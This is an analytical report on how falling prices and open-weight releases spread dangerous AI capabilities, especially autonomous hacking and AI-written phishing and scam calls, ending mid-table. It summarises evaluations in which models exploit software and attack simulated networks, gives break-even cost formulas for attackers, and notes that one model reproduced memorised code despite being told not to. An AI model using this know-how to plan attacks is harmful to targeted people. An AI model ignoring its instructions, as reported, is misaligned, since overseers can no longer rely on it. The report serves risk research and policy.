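# How falling prices for a fixed level of AI capability affect misuse and proliferation

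## The argument in outline, and the terms it needs

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, spend heavily to reach each new level of ability, and for a while only they can offer it. The price then falls as chips improve and other companies get the same results from smaller models. Within months or a few years, many people can afford what only the most expensive system could do before. This is welcome for most purposes, but some abilities would also help someone break into a hospital's network or grow a pathogen. The falling price of those abilities is a public safety problem, because the companies and governments that decide who may use them at the start may be unable to decide it later.

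### Training, inference and the ways to obtain a model

A developer trains a model by running very large amounts of text and other data through a network of numerical parameters (the "weights") and adjusting them until the output is good. Most of the cost of training comes before anyone uses the model. Inference means running the finished model on a particular job, and it costs money every time. Providers mostly charge for it by the token, a chunk of text somewhat shorter than a word, so the inference cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens the model processes. That number varies widely, and reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, can cost less per token than other models but more per task. A person who wants to misuse an existing model normally pays only for inference, since the developer has already paid for the training.

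Models also differ in what their developers publish. The glossary of the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* defines a closed-source model as one whose code, weights and training data are private, and an open-weight model as one whose weights are available to anyone. A fully open-source model also comes with its code and training data. The weights matter most for misuse, because anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

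Users can get access to a capability in three ways, which differ in who can refuse them. The first is the developer's own paid service, where the user needs an account and the developer can watch for abuse or close the account. The second is a third-party host, a company that runs open-weight models on its own machines, sells access to them and decides what to check. The market for these two services is large. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, counting developers and hosts together. The third is running an open-weight model on one's own hardware, where no supplier can refuse the user after the download.

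Safeguards, the measures by which a model or its provider refuses, detects or blocks harmful use, also weaken as a capability spreads to open models. The UK AI Security Institute judges that users can remove safeguards from open models quickly and cheaply, and that closed models are easier to monitor. A developer also cannot recall published weights once others have copied them.

### Fixed and frontier capability

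Frontier capability is the best performance of any AI system at a given date. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, had Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of its capabilities index in November 2026 (*Our latest work*), but later models will displace them.

A fixed capability is a set level of performance whose cost one can follow over time. Take GPQA Diamond, a test made up of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4, the frontier model of March 2023, scored about 33% on it and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In the price data that Epoch AI assembled, Claude 3 Haiku matched that score a year later for $0.50. By December 2024 Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, scored 53% for $0.12, about one three-hundredth of the original price. The frontier had moved on in the meantime, but a score of 33% still meant what it had meant in 2023. (It is a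 low bar. The questions offer four answers each, so guessing yields 25%, and Epoch AI inferred the score of the original GPT-4 from that of a slightly later version.)

How dangerous a model is usually depends on whether it reaches a fixed level of capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner gives the example of a model that could help a novice hack the US power grid. Such a model is no less dangerous once better ones exist, but over time more people can run something equivalent. The capability lag is the time between the first system to reach a capability and the first cheap or open-weight system to match it. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the lag for open models in 2025 was four to eight months on general measures of ability.

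Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens as costs fall with a simple model. Performance *p* depends on the money invested *i* and on the date *t*:

*p* = *f*(*i*, *t*), with *f*(*i*, *t* + 1) > *f*(*i*, *t*).

A given investment buys more AI performance each year, because hardware gets cheaper and better algorithms need fewer operations. The investment needed to reach a fixed performance *p* therefore falls, so more actors can afford capabilities that others already have. This is the access effect. The performance effect is the increase in what a fixed investment *i* buys. It also helps the largest investors, who therefore tend to stay ahead and reach each new capability first, unless performance hits a ceiling beyond which improvement is of little use.

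Pilz and colleagues made this argument about training. In one of their examples, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The reasoning also applies to inference if *i* stands for the money spent on running a model, which is the relevant sum for most would-be misusers.

### How fast the price falls

Published estimates of the fall range from 40% a year to several hundredfold. Much of the spread arises because the estimates price different things.

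Epoch AI took six benchmarks, set thresholds at the scores of successive leading models, and tracked the price of the cheapest model to reach each threshold over time. It fitted lines to the logarithms of those prices and found that they fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the threshold. The median was 50, which would take a price from $50 to $1 in a year. When Epoch AI excluded data from before January 2024, the median rose to 200, though it was doubtful that the fastest rates would persist. The prices are per token, cover models released up to February 2025, and exclude reasoning models.

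Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, a study from the MIT FutureTech group, priced the whole benchmark run instead, multiplying the tokens each model used by what they cost. For models that offered the best available trade-off between score and price, the cost of a given score fell by 5 to 10 times a year. They give three reasons why their figure is below Epoch AI's:

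- Counting tokens captures the extra length of newer models' answers, which a price per token misses.
- Their data begin in April 2024 and so miss any steep drop in the first years of the technology.
- They had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The explanation from timing is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's finding that prices fell faster after January 2024 than before. Token counts are a more plausible explanation. Epoch AI checked this and found that the cost of running a benchmark had fallen at roughly the same pace as token prices (the widest gap was 200 times a year against 400). But its per-token analysis excluded reasoning models, whose answers grew longest.

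Both studies found that prices fell faster at higher levels of performance. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues measured a price fall of about 31 times a year for the best-scoring group of models and 1.7 times for the weakest. Dangerous capabilities appear at the top of the range, so if the pattern holds for them, their price is falling faster than the headline figure suggests. That is far from certain, because these benchmarks consist mostly of exam questions. The study's closest benchmark to hacking is SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software, but it had only 21 data points and a margin of error wide enough to allow for no fall at all.

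Newer work increasingly measures the cost of a finished task. Emberson and Roodman, whose 2026 estimate Zhu cites, tracked that cost across models, reasoning settings and token budgets and found that it had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Epoch AI used the same figure in a headline in September 2026.

Zhu himself finds a far slower decline. He built a price index of the kind a statistics office might use, relating posted prices across the whole market to an estimate of each model's capability. The quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, but did not fall from January to July 2026. His data do not establish a decline in the price of completed tasks. However, they cover only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in Emberson and Roodman's data, and he acknowledges that he cannot use them to test Emberson and Roodman's result.

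A misuser needs only the cheapest model that can do the job, so estimates that track the cheapest model are more relevant here than an index of the whole market, which is the right tool for measuring inflation. However, Zhu reports that the lowest prices in his data also fell more slowly than earlier studies found. He also found that prices were flat for half a year, which is a reason not to project any of these rates far ahead. Prices moved again afterwards. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the effective price of tokens had fallen 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic since the start of August, but these figures do not hold capability constant.

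The table applies each rate to a use of AI that costs $1,000 today. The dollar figures assume that the rate lasts for two years and, in the rows for token prices, that the number of tokens the task takes stays the same.

| Estimate | What it prices | Yearly fall | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median | Tokens, from the cheapest model at a set score | 50 times | $20 | $0.40 |
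| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Completed tasks | 13 times | $77 | $6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole benchmark run at a set score | 5 to 10 times | $100–200 | $10–40 |
| Zhu | Tokens across the market, adjusted for quality | 40% | $600 | $360 |

Under any of the estimates in the first three rows, a price that would deter a lone individual falls within two years to an amount they could easily afford, but under Zhu's it is still a substantial expense.

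### The premises

Toner describes a common argument among people who work on AI safety that advancing capabilities make strict and lasting limits on access necessary. The version below is longer because it separates claims about price and supply from claims about attackers and defenders, and it concludes with a prediction rather than a policy.

1. **Some capabilities are dangerous at the level at which the frontier first reaches them.** An example would be the ability to find flaws in widely used software and write exploits for them, an exploit being working code that uses a flaw to do something the software's owner did not allow.
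2. **The cost of that level falls fast and suppliers multiply.** The claim covers both the price of running a model and the number of places where one can obtain it.
3. **Access controls hold only while suppliers are few and willing.** An access control is any measure that decides who may use a capability, such as customer vetting or restricted release. A single supplier who does not apply it can be enough to defeat it.
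4. **Some of those who gain access want to do harm and were held back by cost or ability.** Most of them would be low-resource actors: people or small groups without the money, staff or expertise of a state or a large criminal organisation. The model also has to give them uplift, meaning a better chance of completing the harmful task than their other tools would.
5. **The targets are still vulnerable when the capability is cheap.** Software owners may not have installed the fixes, for instance, or hospitals may have no better protection against a new disease than they had when the capability first appeared.
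6. **Defenders do not gain as much from the same price fall.** Cheap AI can also find and repair flaws. The premise is that the offence-defence balance, which is how far a technology helps attackers compared with defenders, does not shift far enough to cancel the wider access.

The conclusion is that controls on a dangerous capability work for a short period, after which expected harm rises. Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome multiplied by its size, summed over all outcomes.

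The argument concludes that controls work only briefly and that harm then rises. The first conclusion follows from the claims about cost, supply and control, and the claim about danger explains why it matters. The second also requires attackers, vulnerable targets and lagging defenders. A reader can therefore accept that controls will lapse and still deny that much harm will follow.

These writers dispute premises 1 and 4 the least. Toner thinks it is basically right that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, and that there are enough bad actors for someone to try. She does not say how many of them have so far been held back by cost or lack of ability.

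Zhu's index casts doubt on premise 2, at least for completed tasks and for the first half of 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord raises a related doubt. He argues that recent training methods improve models mainly by having them produce longer outputs, so running costs stay high. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given level of capability still falls fast.

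According to Toner, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang dispute premise 3, arguing that securing advanced chips and model weights and building safeguards into models can keep catastrophic capabilities from malicious actors indefinitely. Toner thinks this is unworkable. She instead disputes that premise 5 is inevitable, because she sees the period before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" in which society can make potential targets harder to hurt. Against premise 6, Pilz and colleagues suggest that large developers could use their stronger models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them with weaker models, though they warn that biotechnology may favour the attacker too heavily for this to work.

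## How a falling price widens access

### Three actors and one capability

In the model from Pilz and colleagues, the function that turns money into performance combines two conversions: money buys computation, and computation buys performance. An investment of *i* dollars pays for *b* = *fₕ*(*i*) arithmetic operations, where *fₕ* is the price performance of the hardware. Training a model with those operations gives a performance of *p* = *fₐ*(*b*), where *fₐ* is the efficiency of the algorithm. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

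*p* = *fₐ*(*fₕ*(*i*)).

The number of operations that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. The computation needed to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022 because algorithms improved. Multiplied together, these rates cut the cost of a fixed result about 3.6-fold a year, close to the roughly 3.8-fold yearly fall in the classifier's training cost given earlier. Most estimates show the price of running a model falling faster.

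Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups to show who gains from this and when. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier. Secondary actors invest a good deal but do not try to lead; an example is a small company that develops models on a limited budget. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academic researchers and small collaborative projects. A model acquires an unspecified "Capability X" once its performance passes some threshold. Nobody can afford to train such a model at time 0. The large investor can afford it at time 1, the secondary actor at time 2 and the compute-limited actor at time 3. By then the large investor and the secondary actor are both well past the threshold, and the large investor may already have found a second dangerous capability that nobody else can reach.

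If the largest investors reach each dangerous capability first, a handful of companies could test for it and warn others. Pilz and colleagues qualify this in two ways. First, capabilities can appear abruptly even when performance improves smoothly, so a developer that does not test rigorously may learn what its model can do only after the public, including malicious users, has had access to it. Second, some specialised models need little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, used about a thousandth as much training computation as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon, and a small laboratory might build such a tool before any large company did.

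The illustration simplifies by assuming that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. In reality, the leaders have lengthened their lead by increasing their budgets much faster than anyone else (GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly up to $100 million) and by keeping many of their best algorithms secret.

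Dropping the assumption that people use only their own models has the opposite effect, and it matters more for misuse. If the secondary actor publishes its weights at time 2, the individual also has Capability X at time 2 and pays only to run it. If a large investor sells access, the individual can have it at time 1, although the investor can refuse customers. Stealing the weights would also bring the date forward for the thief. So when individuals get a capability depends less on what they could afford to train than on what a few well-funded developers decide to release and how much the capability costs to run.

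### How long a given budget has to wait

Suppose that running a capability costs *C* today, that an actor can spend at most *B*, and that the cost falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*gᵗ*. Setting this equal to *B* and solving for *t* gives the waiting time:

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*).

If an attack costs $100,000 to run today, a person with $1,000 can afford it once the cost falls 100-fold. That takes two years if the cost falls 10-fold a year, and about 1.2 years if it falls 50-fold a year (ln 100 / ln 50 = 4.61 / 3.91). The table repeats the calculation for other budgets and for the rates of decline given earlier.

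| Yearly fall in cost | Wait with $10,000 | Wait with $1,000 | Wait with $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold (Epoch AI's median for tokens) | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 13-fold (completed tasks) | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 10-fold (top of Gundlach and colleagues' range) | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 5-fold (bottom of that range) | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 40% (Zhu's index) | 4.5 years | 9 years | 13.5 years |

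Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the budget, every tenfold cut in the budget adds the same delay. If the price falls tenfold a year, a group with $10,000 can afford the capability only two years before someone with $100. Over most of this table, the rate of decline affects the delay more than the budget does, and it is also less certain.

*C* has to be the cost of a success. If one attempt costs $50 and one in twenty works, *C* is about $1,000. The formula assumes prices fall smoothly, but they often drop in a single step when someone releases a new model, so the result is at best an average.

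Falling prices also produce the performance effect, which the formula leaves out because it holds capability fixed. In a Lyptus Research study reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that would take a human 3.1 hours when it had a budget of two million tokens, and 10.5 hours when it had ten million. If the price per token falls fivefold, a person who could afford only the shorter tasks can attempt the longer ones with the same model for the same money.

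The formula's largest omission is supply, since it assumes that someone will sell to the actor. If the only supplier vets its customers, a rejected applicant has to wait until a model without such controls reaches the same level, whether they have a hundred dollars or a million. The actor gains access only once such a model exists and its price is within their budget. Where running costs are already low, the length of the wait depends on the capability lag.

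### The lag in cyber security

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first measurement of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on those skills. For each open model, AISI looked for a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates.

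One set of results comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and breaking encryption. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

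The other results come from cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 sequential steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when new.

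AISI concluded that open models trail closed models by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two open models. V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network, but AISI gives less weight to simulated networks because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

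The open models were cheaper as well. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices.

| Model | Run of 100 million tokens | Short task that both models in the pair always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

At these prices, the waiting-time formula gives a negative number for almost anyone. A person with $100 could afford a full run of Opus 4.6 on the day Anthropic released it. GLM-5.2 differed in that nobody could close that person's account. For tasks of this size, the lag matters far more than the price.

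Other measurements of GLM-5.2's generation agree fairly well. In its own tests, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also found GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities level with those of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so it lagged less in hacking than in general. Lyptus Research estimated that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months. It also found that the length of hacking task the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The lag equals one doubling period, which implies that open models can handle tasks about half as long as closed ones can at the same date.

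### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and no open model had yet caught up with them. AISI warned that it could not use the lag it had measured behind earlier models to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model on The Last Ones and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). ExploitBench consists of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Models have to progress from reaching the faulty code and crashing it, to reading and writing memory they should not touch,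 and finally to arbitrary code execution, which means running any program on the victim's machine.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Only four publicly released closed models had done that before, and the best of them did so in six or seven runs out of ten. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, but it did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

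Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. That was higher than the scores of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4%, according to KrASIA, but still below both US models. Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at exploiting them deeply or running a complete operation.

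GLM-5.3 came two months after GLM-5.2, and Z.ai did not train a new base model for it. On the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, the company attributes every gain to post-training, the training a developer does after the initial, very large run. It also says that cyber capability developed faster than it had expected. This fits the warning from Pilz and colleagues about developers who discover a capability late, although Z.ai was a follower and noticed the capability before it published the weights.

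Accounts differ on how deliberate the improvement was. Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. KrASIA writes that GLM-5.3 was not trained as a dedicated security model and that the ability appeared as post-training expanded. Both can be true if the practice tasks were a small part of a general programme. The difference matters for the claim that suppliers multiply, because if hacking ability is a by-product of training a model to program well, every company that competes on coding will become a supplier, intentionally or not. A developer can avoid this if the ability takes specific practice, by leaving that practice out.

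Anthropic then compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models as capable as Mythos Preview have now reached the public. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). A difference that small could easily be chance. Kumari also reports that on a harder internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had managed none.

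By this measure, weights that match Mythos Preview were published between four and five months after it was announced. Kumari reports that CAISI, in its assessment of 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be about four months behind the US frontier on a combination of cyber benchmarks and described it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model up to that point. Anthropic sells closed models and has a commercial interest in alarm about open ones, so a similar figure from a government body makes the estimate more credible.

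### Why the measurements disagree

Irregular, a firm that tests the security of AI systems, reported a less favorable result for GLM-5.3 in October. The model completed only 3 of the firm's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, even though one successful attempt was enough to count a scenario as complete. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The scenarios were not identical, but that alone can hardly explain such a large gap. The gap is still compatible with a four-month lag, for several reasons.

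When the best closed models improve quickly, an open model can be only a few months behind them and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines an open model's lag as the time since any closed model first reached the same score. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index of ability 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 did, but by then the best closed model scored 60. In hacking, too, open models had a short lag but a wide gap in ability in 2026.

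The measured lag also depends on which US models count as the frontier. CAISI's US comparison models included some that only vetted users could obtain. The lag is longer when measured from the date the first such model exists than from the date the public can buy one. The earlier date is the right one for the premise about access controls, because the controls take effect then.

ExploitBench gives credit for each step toward a working exploit, so Kimi K3 scored 32% without finishing one. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% with partial progress counted and 12% with only finished exploits counted. An attacker needs a finished exploit, so the 12% is closer to what matters for misuse, though a skilled person could also make use of a half-finished one.

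Easy tests also make followers look closer than they are. If a leading model and a follower both solve nearly every task, the test cannot measure the gap between them. When Anthropic adopted ExploitBench and a similar test, it explained that no public exploit benchmark had been hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when the model was announced. The same problem affects any estimate of how the lag is changing. AISI found that the cyber lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI puts the lag on its general index at an average of four months since January 2026, up from the three months it reported earlier. These figures cover different skills and different sets of models, and neither shows that the lag is moving steadily in one direction.

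A lag also can't be measured until an open model has caught up, so average lags leave out the capabilities that open models have not yet matched, which may be the hardest to copy. In July 2026, the lag behind Mythos Preview was still unknown. GLM-5.3 has since caught up with Mythos Preview on one benchmark, but nobody yet knows how long an open model will take to match GPT-6 Astra.

### Long attacks and real targets

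The results on long tasks are the best reason to doubt that a cheap model can replace an expensive one. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones range up to step 11, then stalled. It lagged by four months on short tasks and by almost seven on the range. Similarly, GLM-5.3 reached near-parity on single exploits but completed 3 of 13 scenarios that required a whole operation.

How reassuring this is depends on why a model stalls. AISI says it cannot tell from its data whether a model lacks the skill for a particular step or loses track of a long plan. Trying again does not help if the model lacks the skill, but if it only loses track, an attacker can pay for more attempts or have a person step in where it gets stuck. Kimi K3 completed one run out of ten, which suggests that unreliability was the larger problem for that model. Human help would favour attackers who already know something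 about networks, so parity on short tasks probably helps them more than it helps novices.

The gap on long tasks has also been closing. On The Last Ones, the best open model's average rose from step 11 in June to step 17 in July, although two models are too few to establish a rate.

It is less clear whether benchmark scores carry over to real targets. The White House argued in an April 2026 memorandum that models built by distillation (training on the outputs of a stronger model) only appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks". In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) replied that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer consistently was, citing the cyber capabilities of GLM 5.1, an earlier model from Z.ai, as a counterexample.

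Irregular's tests partly support the sceptics. When it asked GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities in open-source code, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. In another test, the model reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had told it not to. A model that remembers the code may not have discovered the flaw, in which case its score is weak evidence of how it would perform on software it has never seen. This matters less when an attacker's target runs well-known open-source software, because remembered code may work just as well there.

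Simulated networks are also easier to attack than real ones. AISI's ranges have no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and The Last Ones has a path to the goal built in. AISI and CAISI therefore conclude from Kimi K3's complete run only that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

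Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3 on real software in an isolated environment. Over a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. It combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious web page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network devices. In a separate trial, they gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome, and it combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of running time, and cost $20.40.

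These results are hard to dismiss as an artefact of benchmarks, and memorised code cannot easily explain flaws that nobody had reported. But they are a few successes that Anthropic chose to describe, without a count of failures. The 20-minute figure also comes from a professional who knew which flaws to pick and could recognise a working exploit. The results show that the cheap model can do the work for an expert on real software, but not how far a novice would get with it.

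### The price of a finished attack

A model that is cheap per token can still be expensive per task. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives an example from 2025, when one US model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. The US model was GPT-5-mini, which is small while DeepSeek's is very large, as Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* pointed out. CAISI chose it because the two performed similarly, which is the right basis for comparing the cost of a fixed capability. The cheapest way to get a given level of capability can therefore be a closed service, whose provider can refuse requests.

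In AISI's 2026 figures, by contrast, the models with cheaper tokens were also cheaper per solved task. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 for a run of fixed length, but about 45 times cheaper per solved task. GLM-5.2 was 1.8 times cheaper than Opus 4.6 per run and 2.5 times cheaper per solved task. Token prices therefore overstated the saving in the first case and understated it in the second. AISI compared the models only on tasks that both solved every time, which leaves out harder tasks where the cheaper model might have needed many attempts.

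A V4-Pro run cost $1.19 for 100 million tokens, but V4-Pro got less far through the network than Sonnet 4.5, so the figure does not show that a dollar now buys what $85 bought before. On the long attack, the cheapest model in AISI's comparison had not matched the expensive one, and the price of doing so was still unknown.

Failed attempts raise the cost of an attack, but not prohibitively. AISI and CAISI gave no price for Kimi K3, but if a run cost $46, as GLM-5.2's did, a success rate of one in ten would put a complete attack at about $460. On a real network, each failure could also alert the defenders, and an attacker may not get ten attempts at the same target. An attacker who wants one particular victim therefore has reason to choose a reliable model over a cheap one, while an attacker who will settle for any victim can spread the attempts across many networks and let most of them fail.

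### A frontier that has moved on

By the time GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, the best closed models were well ahead of both. Mythos Preview completed an exploit in 14% of attempts in Anthropic's test. In the joint test in July, the most capable models achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20 of 41 vulnerabilities, or 49%. The two tests may have differed in set-up, so the comparison is rough. Some observers also thought Mythos Preview had never been exceptional. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their point that GPT-5.5 was on par with it on a range of cyber benchmarks.

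The leaders still have an advantage, as Pilz and colleagues predicted, but this does little to weaken the claim about a fixed capability. Whether an exploit for a browser flaw works depends on the browser, and a stronger model elsewhere changes that only if someone has used it to find and fix the flaw first.

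## Misuse that is limited by the cost of running a model

A cheaper capability leads to more attacks only where its price was holding attackers back. Many crimes cost almost nothing to attempt but are still uncommon, because they are hard to profit from or likely to end in arrest.

### A break-even test

Suppose someone attacks for money. An attempt succeeds with probability *p* and then brings in *V* dollars. It takes *c* dollars of inference and *k* dollars of everything else, including the attacker's time, servers, phone lines and the risk of punishment (priced at what the attacker would pay to avoid it). The attempt pays on average when

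*p* × *V* > *c* + *k*.

If inference becomes *g* times cheaper, the right-hand side drops to *c*/*g* + *k*, and *k* would remain even if inference were free. The table shows how a 50-fold fall in the price of inference affects two attacks that use the same amount of it. The last two columns give the amount a successful attack must bring in if one attempt in a hundred works.

| Inference cost *c* | Other costs *k* | Total before | Total after | Gain needed before | Gain needed after |
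|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $1 | $11 | $1.20 | $1,100 | $120 |
| $10 | $500 | $510 | $500.20 | $51,000 | $50,020 |

The first attack now costs about a ninth as much, so victims with a ninth as much to lose become worth attacking. The second becomes 2% cheaper, which would change few attackers' decisions.

Inference cost is the binding limit on an attack when *p* × *V* lies between *c*/*g* + *k* and *c* + *k*, because the attack then loses money at the old price and makes money at the new one. If the attack was already profitable at the old price, a lower price may still attract more people, but something other than price had kept them away.

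*V* is the attacker's gain, which can be far smaller than the victim's loss. For a saboteur who earns nothing, *V* is the value they place on the damage.

When a model first becomes able to do a job, it replaces human labour, so a smaller *c* replaces a large part of *k*. Later price cuts reduce only *c*. If a fraudster takes ten minutes to write a personalised email and values the time at $20 an hour, each email costs more than $3 in labour. A model that writes it for less than a cent removes nearly all of that cost, and later price cuts can save only fractions of a cent per email.

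### Phishing emails and scam calls

Phishing messages trick people into opening a malicious link or giving away a password. Spear phishing uses details about the particular victim, and a person used to have to spend time on each message. By 2023 the model was already a minor expense. *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of generating an email at less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) included a cost-benefit analysis from the attacker's side, which attributed the advantage of language models to the time they save and the higher success rate of their messages.

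In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) generated more than 18,000 emails from the public Instagram posts of 200 people, at $0.002 to $0.004 per email. Ten posts per person were enough material for the models. At the higher price, a million emails cost $4,000, which four victims would cover if each successful fraud brought in $1,000. A 50-fold price fall would cut the bill to $80, but a fraudster who cannot find four victims with a million emails is limited by something other than the price of tokens.

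The researchers sent none of these emails. Participants in a user study found them less suspicious than real phishing messages, which is only indirect evidence about how many people would lose money.

For measured responses, the best-known experiment is older. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers and counted who clicked on the link:

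- 12% clicked in a control group that received an ordinary phishing email.
- 54% clicked on an email by human experts.
- 54% clicked on emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself.
- 56% clicked when a person could step in to improve the AI system's work.

With about 25 people per group, the true click rate for the automated emails could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. The volunteers also expected targeted marketing emails, and a click is only the first step towards a loss. The tie with the human experts is hard to interpret too, because the experts wrote one email for their whole group while the AI system wrote a separate one for each person. A human who researched every target might have done better, but with far more labour.

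Heiding and colleagues estimated that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, but only for large audiences. It becomes profitable at about 5,000 targets, because the attacker has to recover the cost of building the system. A cheap model that writes software could reduce that cost, so falling prices may help small-time fraudsters more by making the system cheaper to build than by making the emails cheaper to write.

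Phone calls use more inference. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024), GPT-4o attempted five scams, five times each, against real websites. It succeeded in 36% of attempts, at an average cost of less than $0.75 per successful call. The last column below adds the cost of failed calls, which that average excludes, assuming a failed call costs as much as a successful one.

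| Scam | Success rate | Cost of a successful call | Cost per success with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
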